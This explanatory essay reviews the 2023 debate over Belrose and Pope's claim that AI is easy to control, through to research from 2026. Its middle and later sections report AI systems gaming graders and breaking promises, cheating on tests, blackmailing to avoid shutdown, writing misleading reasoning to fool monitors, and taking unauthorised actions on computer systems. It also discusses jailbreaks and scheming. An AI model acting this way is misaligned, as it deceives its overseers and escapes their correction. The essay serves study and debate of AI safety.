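# Rejecting AI optimism as dangerous complacency: claims that alignment is easy and how they were received

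## What Belrose and Pope claimed, and what an appeal to consequences is

Two AI researchers, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, published the essay *AI is easy to control* on 28 November 2023. They argued that people will probably be able to steer even very capable AI systems, and put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. That estimate is low by the standards of AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Most critics who replied disputed the facts. Some objected instead to the essay's effects, because people who think AI is easy to control may take less care with it.

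Developers train modern AI systems on examples rather than writing their rules by hand, and Belrose and Pope set out to answer the worry that this training could leave a system with aims that nobody chose. If such a system were also more capable than people, it might pursue those aims despite every attempt to stop it. *Alignment* means getting an AI system to have the aims its developers intend. *Control* means being able to steer, correct or stop an AI system, whatever its aims. Belrose and Pope use "control" more broadly, to include shaping a system's behaviour through training, so their title is partly a claim about alignment.

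### The authors, the initiative and the 1%

Pope was a doctoral student in computer science at Oregon State University. In a profile in the university's *The conscience of AI*, Pope estimated the chance of "pure AI doom" at less than 1%, partly because, in Pope's view, many arguments that people made about AI before much of it existed have turned out to be totally wrong.

The essay appeared together with AI Optimists, the website for an initiative the two called AI Optimism. Belrose spoke of an "Optimist community" whose members were preparing more posts against the arguments for pessimism. The name caused some trouble because "optimist" can describe a temperament as easily as a considered opinion. Belrose explained that it stood for the belief that alignment is easy, plus a couple of ethical and political values. An AI optimist, in this sense, believes on the evidence that alignment or control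 will probably succeed. People on the other side use the word in much the same way. If Anyone Builds It's *Are you just pessimistic?* is a web page that accompanies a book predicting disaster from superhuman AI. Its writers call themselves optimistic about a technology when they think it more promising than the average person does, and they say they have no general tendency towards optimism or pessimism.

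Belrose and Pope used "easy" mostly as a comparison. They held that AI, including superhuman AI, will stay "much more controllable than humans for the foreseeable future", and that people already solve harder alignment problems whenever they raise a child or train a pet. They allowed that future systems might think too fast for anyone to supervise directly, which would weaken control in the strict sense, but they argued that it would still be easy to give those systems human values.

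Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of AI that works like a brain, quotes the essay most fully in his reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose* (2023). He reports that the two described their 1% as "a tail risk worth considering", meaning an improbable but very bad outcome, and denied that it was the main source of risk in the world. Belrose later added that the figure leaves out misuse, which is deliberate use of AI to cause harm. Belrose did not expect misuse to end in catastrophe either, reasoning that decent people have more or less contained dangerous ones for millennia and that well-behaved AI systems should be able to contain rogue ones. But for doom caused by someone acting alone, Belrose would say only that the probability was far below 50%, a much looser claim than 1%. Pope had earlier warned that the controllability of AI could concentrate power in governments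 and large companies to a degree that no society has yet seen.

These details matter when comparing the 1% with other people's estimates. Such estimates are usually called p(doom), the probability of an AI catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) points out that some people use the term to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at the AI company Anthropic, puts the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The 1%, as Byrnes reports it, has no time limit, so the gap between the two estimates is, if anything, wider than it looks.

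### The argument, step by step

Pope had worked out much of the case in earlier essays, including *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, which the joint essay cites. The argument starts from the access developers have to a neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems. A neural network turns inputs into outputs using a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights, and developers can read and change any of them. Nobody can do the equivalent to a brain. Byrnes agrees on this point, since even a mouse has far too many neurons for anyone to measure and manipulate them all in real time. Belrose and Pope therefore called AI systems "white boxes" and human brains "black boxes".

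The phrase misled some readers. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group long known for its pessimism about AI, took it as a claim about understanding. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) objected that having the weights is a long way from knowing what goes on inside. Pope answered in the comments that the claim was about optimisation and had almost nothing to do with understanding. He argued that being able to adjust a system's internals directly gives someone more control than working on it only from outside, even if they have no idea how the system works.

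The direct adjustment they had in mind is gradient-based training, in which a computer works out how a small change to each weight would affect the network's error on its training examples, shifts all the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Parents cannot calculate which connections in a child's brain to alter, so they use role models, rewards and punishments, which Belrose and Pope described as "poking and prodding" at the brain's learning from the outside. They still found it striking how well this works. Most people absorb the values of their culture and are reasonably kind, although plenty are selfish when they can get away with it, and some children do the opposite of what their parents say just to rebel. Belrose and Pope reasoned that if crude methods work this well on humans, much more precise ones should work better on AI.

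One passage applies this to the scenario people fear most, an AI system that behaves well during training while secretly planning to kill its makers. Belrose and Pope argued that gradient descent, the standard form of gradient-based training, would make such a plan less likely over time. The plan would take up some of the network's circuitry without improving performance on the training task, so each round of adjustment would tend to break up that circuitry and reuse it for the task.

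Pope had given another reason in earlier writing. Some researchers think that training could easily produce a system with an arbitrary aim, which then works out that it should score well in training to pursue that aim later. Pope replied that training favours short chains of computation over long ones, because a short chain can fit into a network in more ways. In a ten-layer network, for example, a chain of ten successive steps has only one possible position, whereas a chain of five can start at any of six layers. A system that reasons its way from a hidden aim to good behaviour would need more steps than one that simply does the task, so on Pope's view training is less likely to produce it.

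Pessimists often compare AI training to evolution. They argue that natural selection "trained" humans to have offspring, yet humans invented contraception, so an AI system might likewise drop the aims of its training once it became clever enough. Belrose and Pope rejected the comparison. Pope argued that, though both are called optimisation processes, evolution and AI training work so differently that the outcome of one is no guide to the outcome of the other, and that the troubling results in the human case had causes specific to evolution.

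Developers also control everything that an AI system takes in. Pope had earlier compared this with persuading a colleague, who remembers the one attempt a person gets, whereas a developer can try thousands of different prompts on the same model and wipe its memory after each. Belrose added, in reply to Byrnes, that developers can cut a system's reasoning short, make it explain itself in human language, or return it to an earlier state. They can also alter the system's internal activity while it runs. For Pope, the closest human equivalent is getting somebody drunk, hoping to make them more agreeable.

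Belrose and Pope also expected control over AI systems to improve faster than control over humans. Researchers can reset a model exactly, so, unlike psychologists, they can repeat an experiment under identical conditions, change one thing, and see what difference it makes, without the model adapting to earlier attempts. Pope pointed out that a $50 million procedure for perfectly controlling one human would be a poor investment, but the same procedure for an AI system would be well worth the money, because developers can copy the result as often as they like. AI systems also have no legal rights that restrict what researchers may try on them.

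Belrose and Pope argued that human values are simple. Nearly everyone in a society shares and understands its basic values, and children pick them up within a few years. Science and technology can grow ever more complicated because specialists divide the work, but morality has to stay simple enough for each person to learn. Language models train on huge amounts of human writing, and Belrose and Pope thought the models of 2023 were already good at judging the morality of complex actions. Pope had cited a comparison in which GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, gave pretty similar answers to humans on moral questions.

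Soares thought this part confused knowing what people want with caring about it. Pope denied this and said the point was about the order in which a system acquires its traits. He argued that a network can easily learn human values and build them into its decisions, so developers training increasingly capable systems should get an aligned one well before they get one that could destroy civilisation. The essay adds that an AI system that learns morality first will want to help people keep it moral as it becomes more powerful.

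Belrose and Pope argued that "jailbreaks are themselves an AI control method", a line that the AI safety researcher Sam Marks quoted in a comment on Byrnes's post. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developers trained it not to do, and some people take the success of jailbreaks as proof that AI is hard to control. Pope had earlier made the argument with an example. Developers train a model never to insult anyone, users who want insults find a prompt that produces them, and the developers train the model again. At each stage the model does what the most recent person to work on it wanted. Pope said that concluding from this that models have some inner resistance to control would be like watching table tennis and deciding that the ball has an intrinsic property of reversing direction.

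The last step extends the argument from present systems to much stronger ones. Belrose and Pope argued that each generation of controllable AI can help people control the next, and that this could continue "even to very high levels of capability", with no obvious point at which it would have to stop. Byrnes had assumed that the arguments were only about large language models, the text-trained systems behind chatbots. Belrose replied that they apply to a wide range of possible AI designs, basically as long as developers use some white-box method to align them.

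### Appeals to consequences

An appeal to consequences treats the good or bad effects of believing a claim as evidence that the claim is true or false. Suppose someone reasons, "If I believed my smoke alarm worked, I would stop watching the stove, so the alarm probably doesn't work." They may be right that they would stop watching the stove, but they would have to press the test button to find out whether the alarm works.

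An appeal to consequences is a narrower mistake than its name suggests. People often rightly test a claim by what would happen if it were *true*. If pressing the button would set off a working alarm, and pressing it does nothing, then the alarm is broken. The mistake is to judge whether a claim is true by what would happen if somebody *believed* it. The effects of a belief can still be a good reason to do something. "I tend to get careless when I feel safe, so I'll make a rule of checking the stove" is sensible, and it leaves open whether the alarm works.

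The same distinction applies to the essay. It is an appeal to consequences to argue that AI must be hard to control because people who believe it is easy to control will grow careless. Arguing that we should be slow to spread that belief for the same reason is not an appeal to consequences, because the conclusion is about conduct. That argument might still be a bad one if people do not grow careless or if silence does more harm. Optimists can commit the fallacy just as easily, for example by rejecting a pessimistic view of AI because it is demoralising.

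The claim raises three separate questions: whether it is true, how people should act while they are unsure, and whether anyone should publicise it. Only evidence about AI systems and the people who build them, such as how training works and how systems change as they become more capable, bears on whether the claim is true. How people should act depends on the probability, the size of the possible loss and the cost of guarding against it. A reader could fully accept the 1% estimate and still want expensive precautions, because the possible loss is all of humanity. Whether anyone should publicise the claim depends on who will hear it, what they will do differently, and what everyone loses if researchers start keeping their honest estimates to themselves.

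Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. Byrnes thought that nobody who considered the matter carefully and fairly could put the chance of a catastrophic AI takeover as low as 1%, but he was still glad that Belrose and Pope had made their case publicly. Someone else might find their arguments convincing and wish they had not published them.

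## Replies that disputed the facts, and where the dispute stands

The best-known critics in 2023 conceded a good deal to Belrose and Pope but argued that the two were wrong about AI, or at least far too confident. Sam Marks, in a long comment under Byrnes's post, agreed that developers have ways of shaping an AI system that nobody has with a human, that evolution is in many respects a misleading comparison, and that AI systems should have little trouble imitating human value judgements. The two sides disagreed about how much these advantages would help, especially once AI systems became too capable for people to check.

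### The objections of 2023

Byrnes thought the essay applied to only one type of AI. He found many of its claims plausible if developers keep training powerful systems much as they train chatbots, though he found the pessimists' claims about such systems plausible too. But he expects AI that keeps changing its own weights while it thinks, as a brain does. A person can work out something new about string theory while staring into space, so controlling such a system's inputs might give developers little control over what it ends up thinking. Experiments would be harder to repeat, because even reading a newspaper would slightly change the system. Byrnes also pointed out that people can keep a secret desire for years without their brains overwriting it, so training might not always remove a hidden plan.

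Belrose, who thought the arguments covered such AI too, replied that researchers could let a system learn for a while in various environments and see what happened. Belrose conceded that this kind of learning is less stable, but argued that the instability damages capabilities as well as alignment. A critic would therefore have to show that it damages alignment much more, and in ways that testing would miss. This is a fair answer to someone who predicts disaster, but it gives rather weak support to a 1% estimate, because nobody had a powerful system of this kind to test.

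Byrnes would have stayed pessimistic even if alignment had an easy technical solution, because people might not use it. Someone who badly wants better solar cells, or victory in a war, may decide that the best way to succeed is to build an AI system that pursues that goal just as intensely. Others may think it unethical to build only subservient AI. Byrnes therefore expected the world to contain both well-supervised and power-seeking systems, and leaned towards thinking humanity would not survive this. Belrose disagreed about whether defenders or attackers would win, and expected well-behaved AI systems to contain the rogue ones.

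Nate Soares objected that having the weights is not the same as understanding them. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, he agreed that researchers could probably work out what goes on inside AI systems eventually. But he argued that well before they learned enough to align a system, they would learn enough to make it more capable, and somebody would do so. People would then have to rely on their first theory of how an AI system behaves once it has a real chance to overpower them. First theories often fail outside the conditions in which scientists tested them, as Newtonian mechanics did at high energies. Physicists could correct Newton's theory, but people might not survive a mistake about superhuman AI. Pope replied that adjusting the weights directly works with or without understanding, which answered Soares's point about understanding but not his concern that people might not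 get a second try.

Marks was more worried about what training rewards. Human evaluators can only reward what looks good to them, which is not always what they would want if they knew everything. For example, if overseers press a thumbs-up button exactly when they are happy with an answer, a model that wants them to be happy will get the same scores in training as one that knows about the button and wants them to press it. Belrose and Pope had argued that human values are easy to learn, but Marks thought this didn't help. If the reward favours looking good over being good, training will push a model towards looking good, however easy it is to learn to be good. The problem might also appear suddenly, since fooling the evaluators only earns a model more reward once it can do it well.

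Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, examined the claim that each generation of controllable AI can help control the next. He thought the argument worked if each generation could make the next one aligned in a fairly strong sense. In his view, it didn't clearly work if developers could only monitor and test each new model enough to prevent a catastrophe while getting useful work out of it. For example, every AI system smarter than humans might be secretly misaligned but behave well until its tasks became extremely hard for a human to oversee. The safeguards would then work for several generations before failing at the most important one.

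Greenblatt saw hope in using roughly human-level models to speed up safety research. But he thought the job might need the equivalent of the 300 best safety researchers working for 500 years, and he put the risk of catastrophic misalignment from running huge numbers of human-level systems at about 15%. Marks guessed that this was the biggest disagreement with Belrose and Pope, and asked them for an argument beyond a feeling that trial and error should work.

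### Do models learn to please the grader?

Marks's thumbs-up button was a thought experiment, but in July 2026 researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, measured something close to it in a real model. Their paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), concerns reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks, a grader (often automatic) scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever scored well. They call a model "reward-seeking" to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to measure because a model that follows its developers' intentions and a model that acts only to get high scores behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers intended.

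The researchers separated the two by changing what the model believed. They took two copies of the same model and trained each on invented articles, papers and textbooks. One copy read that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way of writing a repeated operation in the programming language Python, while some other authority, such as the user or OpenAI's leadership, prefers the more traditional for-loop. The other copy read the reverse. Both then did coding tasks, and the researchers calculated a "grader gap":

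grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and the other authority prefers loops) − (rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers loops and the other authority prefers comprehensions)

The gap would be 100 percentage points for a model that always followed the grader, −100 for one that always followed the other authority, and 0 for one unaffected by either. The subtraction also removes the effect of mere exposure to a lot of text about comprehensions.

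The team applied this to snapshots from one training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, none of which had been through safety training. The gap in the grader's favour tended to grow from early to late snapshots. In documents where two other authorities conflicted, the gap stayed small and fairly flat, so the model was not just becoming more obedient in general.

The accompanying paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describes an honesty test in which the model must promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then finds it cannot finish the task without it. A late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. An earlier snapshot broke it 40% and 24% of the time, so the difference had grown from 16 points to 78. The method also gave sensible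 results on models with known habits. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b had an average gap of 33 points on comprehensions, while a version that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had trained to cheat on its tests had an average gap of 86.

This is good evidence that Marks's worry was real, at least in one training run. Developers put models through safety training before release, and the o3 experiment doesn't show how much of the habit would survive it. An optimist could take some comfort from the 9%, since changing one belief made the model keep its word about nine times out of ten. But the aim of pleasing the grader improves performance, so training can strengthen it. Belrose and Pope had argued that training would break up a hidden aim because the aim does nothing for performance, and that reason doesn't apply here. Højmark and colleagues add that the aim of pleasing the grader may be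 hard to train away, because punishing a model for bad behaviour may only teach it more about what graders reward.

### Having the weights and understanding them

Soares doubted in 2023 that interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, would move fast enough, and so far he has been right about its speed. By 2026, two leading teams had lowered their ambitions. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long aimed to understand fully how models work by breaking them into interpretable parts, but now concentrates on research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team.

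Lindsey's reasons for the change are less one-sided. Researchers have often monitored models by reading the reasoning they write out before answering, but this is becoming less dependable. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Inspecting a model's internal activity directly is therefore more valuable. Anthropic already runs monitors based on tools for doing this, although Lindsey's team does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

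Nobody could fit a monitor like this to a human brain, so developers are using the kind of access that Belrose and Pope said would help them. The slow progress of interpretability also doesn't refute Pope's narrower claim that adjusting the weights gives control even to someone who doesn't understand them. The o3 result is harder to reconcile with that claim, because adjusting the weights to raise the score seems to have produced the unwanted habit.

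### The optimists who came later

By late 2025 optimists had two more years of experience with much more capable models to draw on, and that November some argued that alignment would happen more or less by default. Pessimists had long predicted that heavy reinforcement learning would turn models into ruthless pursuers of their scores, but the models in use seemed helpful, rather naive, and better with each release at following their developers' intentions. When models did deceive people, it was often in tests containing hints that somebody wanted them to. Apollo Research, for instance, had found that a model put in charge of trading shares would use inside information under pressure and then cover this up, but the rate fell to nearly zero when its instructions strongly discouraged such behaviour. Cundy and Gleave had reduced a model's lying from 25% to 5% by training it against a lie detector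 that read its internal activity.

Some critics said the optimists' claims did not match their own experience. One asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document and got convincing passages that were not in it. When the critic insisted on real quotations, ChatGPT invented more. The optimists called this unreliability, but the critic thought "lying" was a better description. The difference matters because honest mistakes should become rarer as models improve, while deliberate deception could become more common and harder to catch. Anthropic's own tests also counted against the optimists' view. Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when instructed to say if a task was impossible.

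A more serious reply was that the dangerous behaviour might not have started yet. A chess program does not steer towards good endgames until it can tell which endgames are good. Likewise, gaining power helps with almost any goal, but a model may have no use for it until it gets better at planning. The optimists answered that a chess program that could talk would talk constantly about winning. The models of 2025 wrote out their reasoning and could explain the theory of power-seeking, yet the optimists had never seen one plot to take over the world. Their critics thought the models were still too poor at reasoning about cause and effect for this to be much evidence.

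In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger (2025) accepted that current models were pretty well aligned. He leaned towards preferring what Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, would want after ideal reflection over what a typical human would, though he called it a close decision. But he argued that developers had not yet met the hard parts of the problem, because people could still understand what models were doing. Some models had already behaved well for the wrong reasons, but they were easy to spot because they wrote those reasons down.

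Hubinger remained most worried about reinforcement learning over long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. In early 2024 he had put the chance that it would cause catastrophic misalignment at 20–25%, compared with 5–10% for training on text alone. He had since lowered the estimate for text to 1–5%, which favours Belrose and Pope, who relied heavily on what models learn from human writing. Long real-world tasks reward gathering money and influence. They may also produce a model with long-term aims of its own, which would have a motive to behave well in training so that nobody changed those aims. Scoring its results would then do nothing to correct it. Hubinger thought developers had hardly begun this kind of training, so the good behaviour of existing models was weak evidence about it. Some optimists disagreed. They pointed out that the methods that produced capable AI had not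 so far produced ruthless optimisers, and they counted this as evidence too.

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, was more hopeful. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike (2026) recalls being nervous in early 2025, when models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning were cheating on tests and lying in evaluations. He wrote an internal memo about it that "didn't age well". His main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to get the model being tested to misbehave and another judges the result. Researchers choose the situation to investigate, such as an imminent shutdown that the model could prevent by harming people. In these audits Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, did much better than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5 did better again in November. OpenAI's and Google's models improved too. Some fairly simple additions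 to training had cut one group of problems, including blackmail to avoid shutdown, to essentially zero.

Leike calls the audits very imperfect but the best measure available. One weakness is that a model may notice it is being tested. Leike's team found some training data that made Opus 4.5 more alert to tests, and after they removed that data the model became both less alert and less misaligned, which is reassuring. The o3 study, six months later, gives another reason to be cautious about audits, because a model whose behavior is aimed at pleasing graders should do well in an audit however it behaves elsewhere. That study did not test Claude, so it doesn't show that Leike's improvements were illusory.

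Leike also said the evidence was limited because developers were still doing alignment "on easy mode", with models that were not really superhuman and whose outputs people could read and understand. How to align a model whose actions people cannot follow was still unsolved. Leike hoped to avoid tackling that problem directly by building a model that people can trust and that is as good as humans at alignment research, then letting it find the answer. This plan is a more modest version of Belrose and Pope's argument that each generation can help control the next, and it still needs the strong alignment that Greenblatt asked for. Hubinger thought the plan was very good, but warned that developers might run into the hard problems while trying to align the automated researcher itself. A commenter on Leike's post added that many copies of one model would tend to make the same subtle mistakes,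 with nobody independent to catch them.

### The position in December 2026

In August 2026 Anthropic reported, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that Claude models had taken unauthorised actions on real computer systems during security tests that ran without some of the usual safeguards. The company blamed its operational security and two alignment problems, one of them a willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task. These incidents count against the view that models now reliably do what their developers intend, though such behaviour seems rare. For *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found only four cases of unauthorised access that serious, though it selected only 9.2 million for closer review, after an initial scan for signs of internet access. Incidents of this size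 are more relevant to Belrose and Pope's reasons for thinking the chance of human extinction is low than to the chance itself, about which they give little direct evidence.

Hubinger had become more worried by then. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) quotes him as saying in September that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". The Axios article draws on more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies, and reports that many employees no longer believe the most powerful unreleased models can be released safely. The sources said that these models had been difficult or even impossible to control in internal tests, and that some had written misleading reasoning to satisfy the people monitoring them. Some insiders thought this could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop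 training new models. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. Outsiders cannot check these anonymous claims about unreleased models, but if they are right, the easy mode that Leike described is coming to an end.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, still held in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that people can build AI safely and that the right choices can make the risks "very small", but he wanted the industry to slow down. In a passage of the essay that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, Amodei says that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay,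 but it shows that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment for its next generation of models than it had at the time. Belrose and Pope had expected each generation to make the next one easier to control.

Amodei's critics thought this was still too hopeful. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complained that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wrote that members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, do not believe anyone is within a year or two of knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligent AI, even with AI systems speeding up the research. They think making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and probably an international agreement.

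## The objection that optimism makes people careless, and the evidence for it

Amodei's critics thought his hopes for safe AI were unrealistic. Another complaint is that hopeful views of AI do harm as they spread, because people who believe them stop being careful. Karl von Wendt, a novelist who had also founded four companies, made this objection clearly in *The benefits and risks of optimism (about AI safety)* (2023), which appeared five days after Belrose and Pope's essay. He left the arguments about AI to people better qualified to criticise them and wrote about when optimism is sensible and when it is dangerous.

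### Von Wendt's argument

Von Wendt defines optimism as a tendency to give good outcomes more weight, and bad outcomes less, than their expected value warrants. A perfect reasoner would never be an optimist in this sense, but he thinks the bias is often useful. Twenty publishers rejected his first book and nobody wanted the next two, but the fourth became a bestseller, and he has published almost 70. He wrote in his spare time, so he risked little except wasted effort, and he avoided large debts when he founded companies because he had a family to support. He would not recommend optimism to someone about to eat an unknown mushroom, or to people responsible for aircraft safety.

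Optimism suits bets with a small downside and a large upside, and von Wendt thinks that racing to build very powerful AI is the opposite kind of bet. As he sees it, the downside is the destruction of humanity's future, and the upside is mostly money for people who are already extremely rich, plus some wider benefits that safer methods could largely provide. Someone who expects AI to cure major diseases would put the upside much higher. Von Wendt doesn't object to optimism about a particular line of safety research, since failure there wastes only the researchers' time.

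He then argued that optimism is contagious, and that politicians like it because voters do. He was trying to raise concern about AI in Germany, and he suspected that the appeal of optimism partly explained why the German government wanted to leave foundation models (the large general-purpose models behind chatbots) out of the European Union's AI Act. If respected researchers founded an organisation called "AI Optimism", he expected the public to become more optimistic even if specialists were sceptical. He concluded that general AI optimism is a bad idea as long as nobody can prove they have solved the problem of controlling AI, and he thought this conclusion "largely independent" of how difficult the problem is.

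The first part of this objection depends heavily on how optimism is defined. If optimism is a bias, it is a bad guide to a bet that could kill everyone, which is obvious without studying AI. But a person who estimates a risk correctly is not biased, however low the estimate. Belrose replied in the comments that she and Pope did "not at all" use the word to mean a bias. On the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a commenter called titotal compared their optimism with being optimistic about a relationship, which usually just means believing that it will go well.

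Von Wendt answered that the two meanings are hard to separate in practice. When he wants to start a company, he convinces himself that it will work, and he suspected that Belrose and Pope had done something similar, though he admitted he couldn't prove it. His better point was that even if Belrose and Pope had weighed the evidence fairly, their readers might not, because people want good news and look for confirmation of it. This version of the objection depends only on readers becoming less careful, which somebody could test.

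### Caveats and forum votes

Von Wendt also thought that authors with a balanced view would have added "massive caveats" and pointed out weaknesses in their own arguments. titotal called this a selective demand, saying that pessimists have biases too and nobody asks them for the same caveats. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk, made a similar complaint and added that a fair look at the evidence may still lead to a strong conclusion.

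Von Wendt conceded that some pessimists, possibly including himself, lean too far towards expecting bad outcomes, but argued that this bias does more good than harm in AI safety, just as optimism does where failure does little damage. This is consistent, but it defends pessimism as useful rather than accurate, so a reader who wants to know how dangerous AI is should discount what such pessimists report. Belrose was already doing something like this, on the grounds that people who choose to work on AI safety tend to be more pessimistic to begin with.

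Readers of both forums vote posts up or down, and on LessWrong they seem to have preferred the factual objections. Von Wendt's post scored −7 there, compared with 26 for Soares's reply and 197 for Byrnes's. But on the EA Forum, von Wendt's post scored 3 and Soares's scored −17. Another factual reply, Mikhail Samin's *Some quick thoughts on "AI is easy to control"* (2023), scored 5 there.

These scores are weak evidence about which type of objection people found convincing. Soares had said that he only skimmed the essay, and one commenter who supported downvoting his post argued that anyone too busy to read an article is too busy to post about it. Another commenter had expected a more finished post. Votes therefore reflect effort and tone as well as agreement, and a few voters can turn a score as small as +3 negative. Byrnes's post was also much more thorough than the others, which might by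 itself explain its 197 points.

### The opposite worry

In a memo from early 2024, the alignment researcher Alex Turner worried that lobbyists, activists and researchers in Washington were proposing sweeping laws, some of them based on unsound pessimistic arguments about AI. Turner's worry, like von Wendt's, was about consequences, but Turner spent most of the memo trying to show that the arguments were unsound.

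The main target was the "counting argument", the claim that training will probably produce an AI system that secretly schemes against its developers, because a schemer could have any of a vast range of goals and still behave well in training, whereas an honest system needs fairly specific goals. Turner replied that the same reasoning gives a false answer in a case that researchers can check. A neural network trained on 992 examples of adding four-digit numbers learns to add new pairs correctly. There are 100 million possible pairs, so an astronomical number of rules would fit all 992 examples and get nearly every other sum wrong, while very few would fit the examples and also add correctly. Counting the rules would therefore lead researchers to expect, wrongly, that the network will fail on new sums.

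Hubinger, whose views on alignment had helped make the argument prominent, agreed that counting rules in this way was invalid. He said his own version counted possible settings of the network's weights, but Turner thought nobody understood those well enough to count them. Turner did not claim to have shown that alignment is easy, and still wanted developers to test for scheming. The memo also said nobody had ever trained an AI system that intentionally tries to maximise its reward. The o3 experiments of July 2026 now make that claim look doubtful, and Turner's concern about bad laws does not affect whether it was right.

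### Do optimists relax?

One optimist, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, did stop working on the problem. He had worked at the safety organisations FAR.AI and Redwood Research, and he left an AI safety job in December 2025. The AI news publication Transformer reports in *No, alignment isn’t solved* that he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work because he expected current methods to be enough. The month before he left, he wrote in *Alignment will happen by default* that developers should still do the obvious alignment work and watch for signs of trouble. But he wanted to move effort towards other problems, such as factory farming, the welfare of digital minds, bioterrorism, and the danger of one person gaining permanent power over everyone else. He also warned that people who work on a problem have an incentive to make it look bigger.

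He became more confident and then did less about the risk, as the complacency objection predicts. But if he was right about alignment, this wasn't complacency, because he moved his time from a problem that others would solve anyway to problems where he was needed more. He had also reached his view by studying the evidence himself, so his case is a poor guide to how optimism affects people who pick it up from a website.

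Other optimists asked for more effort. Jan Leike, who thinks alignment is looking more solvable, told Transformer, "Just because a problem is solvable, this doesn’t mean it’s solved." *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* expresses optimism that researchers could learn to align superhuman AI, but says far too few of them are trying. Amodei is also hopeful, but he delayed training Anthropic's next model.

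Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, gave a reason why hope might increase effort. He argued in 2023 that humanity had a reasonable chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if it handled the problem badly, and added that this was "not meant to make anyone relax". His point was that effort matters most when the outcome could go either way. He had in mind a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve on which the probability of success, *p*, rises with effort, *x*. In its simplest form:

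*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*x*)), with slope *p*(1 − *p*)

The slope shows how much a little extra effort improves the odds. It is 0.25 when success is 50% likely but only about 0.01 when success is 1% likely, so someone who stops believing that doom is nearly certain has more reason to work. But the slope is also about 0.01 when success is 99% likely. Karnofsky's argument therefore supports moderate optimism much better than it supports telling people that the risk is 1%, as Belrose and Pope do, although even a tiny improvement may be worth a lot when the possible loss is all of humanity.

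Despair can also stop people from acting. Over the previous two years, Von Wendt had become less hopeful about persuading Germany to take AI risk seriously, and he was finding it harder to make himself try. He thought a bit of optimism might help. *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* also defends hope partly on the grounds that despair achieves nothing. It was written by someone who moved from Australia to work at Anthropic before finishing a PhD because the situation seemed so urgent.

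These cases show that optimism and effort can go together, but not how often they do. People who have stopped worrying about AI rarely write essays urging others to work on it, so such essays come disproportionately from optimists who still care. The warnings to readers not to relax also suggest that optimism might lead some of them to do so.

### Does feeling safer make people less careful?

Researchers have studied a similar question about safety equipment. Risk compensation means taking more risk because you believe you are better protected, as a cyclist might by riding faster in a helmet. *Bicycle helmets and risky behaviour* (Esmaeilikia et al., 2019) reviewed 23 studies of whether helmets have this effect. Eighteen found no support for it, three had mixed results, and the two that supported it came from the same laboratory. Many of the studies found that people who wore helmets rode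 more safely, though cautious people may be more likely to wear one.

Face masks raised the same concern during the COVID-19 pandemic, because people wearing them might neglect other precautions. In *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?* (2020), Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau looked at six experiments, covering more than 2,000 households, that assigned some people to wear masks and measured hand hygiene. Mask wearers did not wash their hands less, and in two experiments they reported washing them more. None of the experiments measured social distancing or was designed to study risk compensation.

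These results count against the idea that people generally keep their total risk constant by taking more risks whenever they feel safer. They are less informative about AI developers. Wearing a helmet reminds a cyclist of a danger, whereas someone who argues that AI is easy to control is telling people that the danger is small. Careless cyclists also bear much of the risk themselves, while a company that skips a safety test keeps the advantage over its competitors and shares the risk with everyone else.

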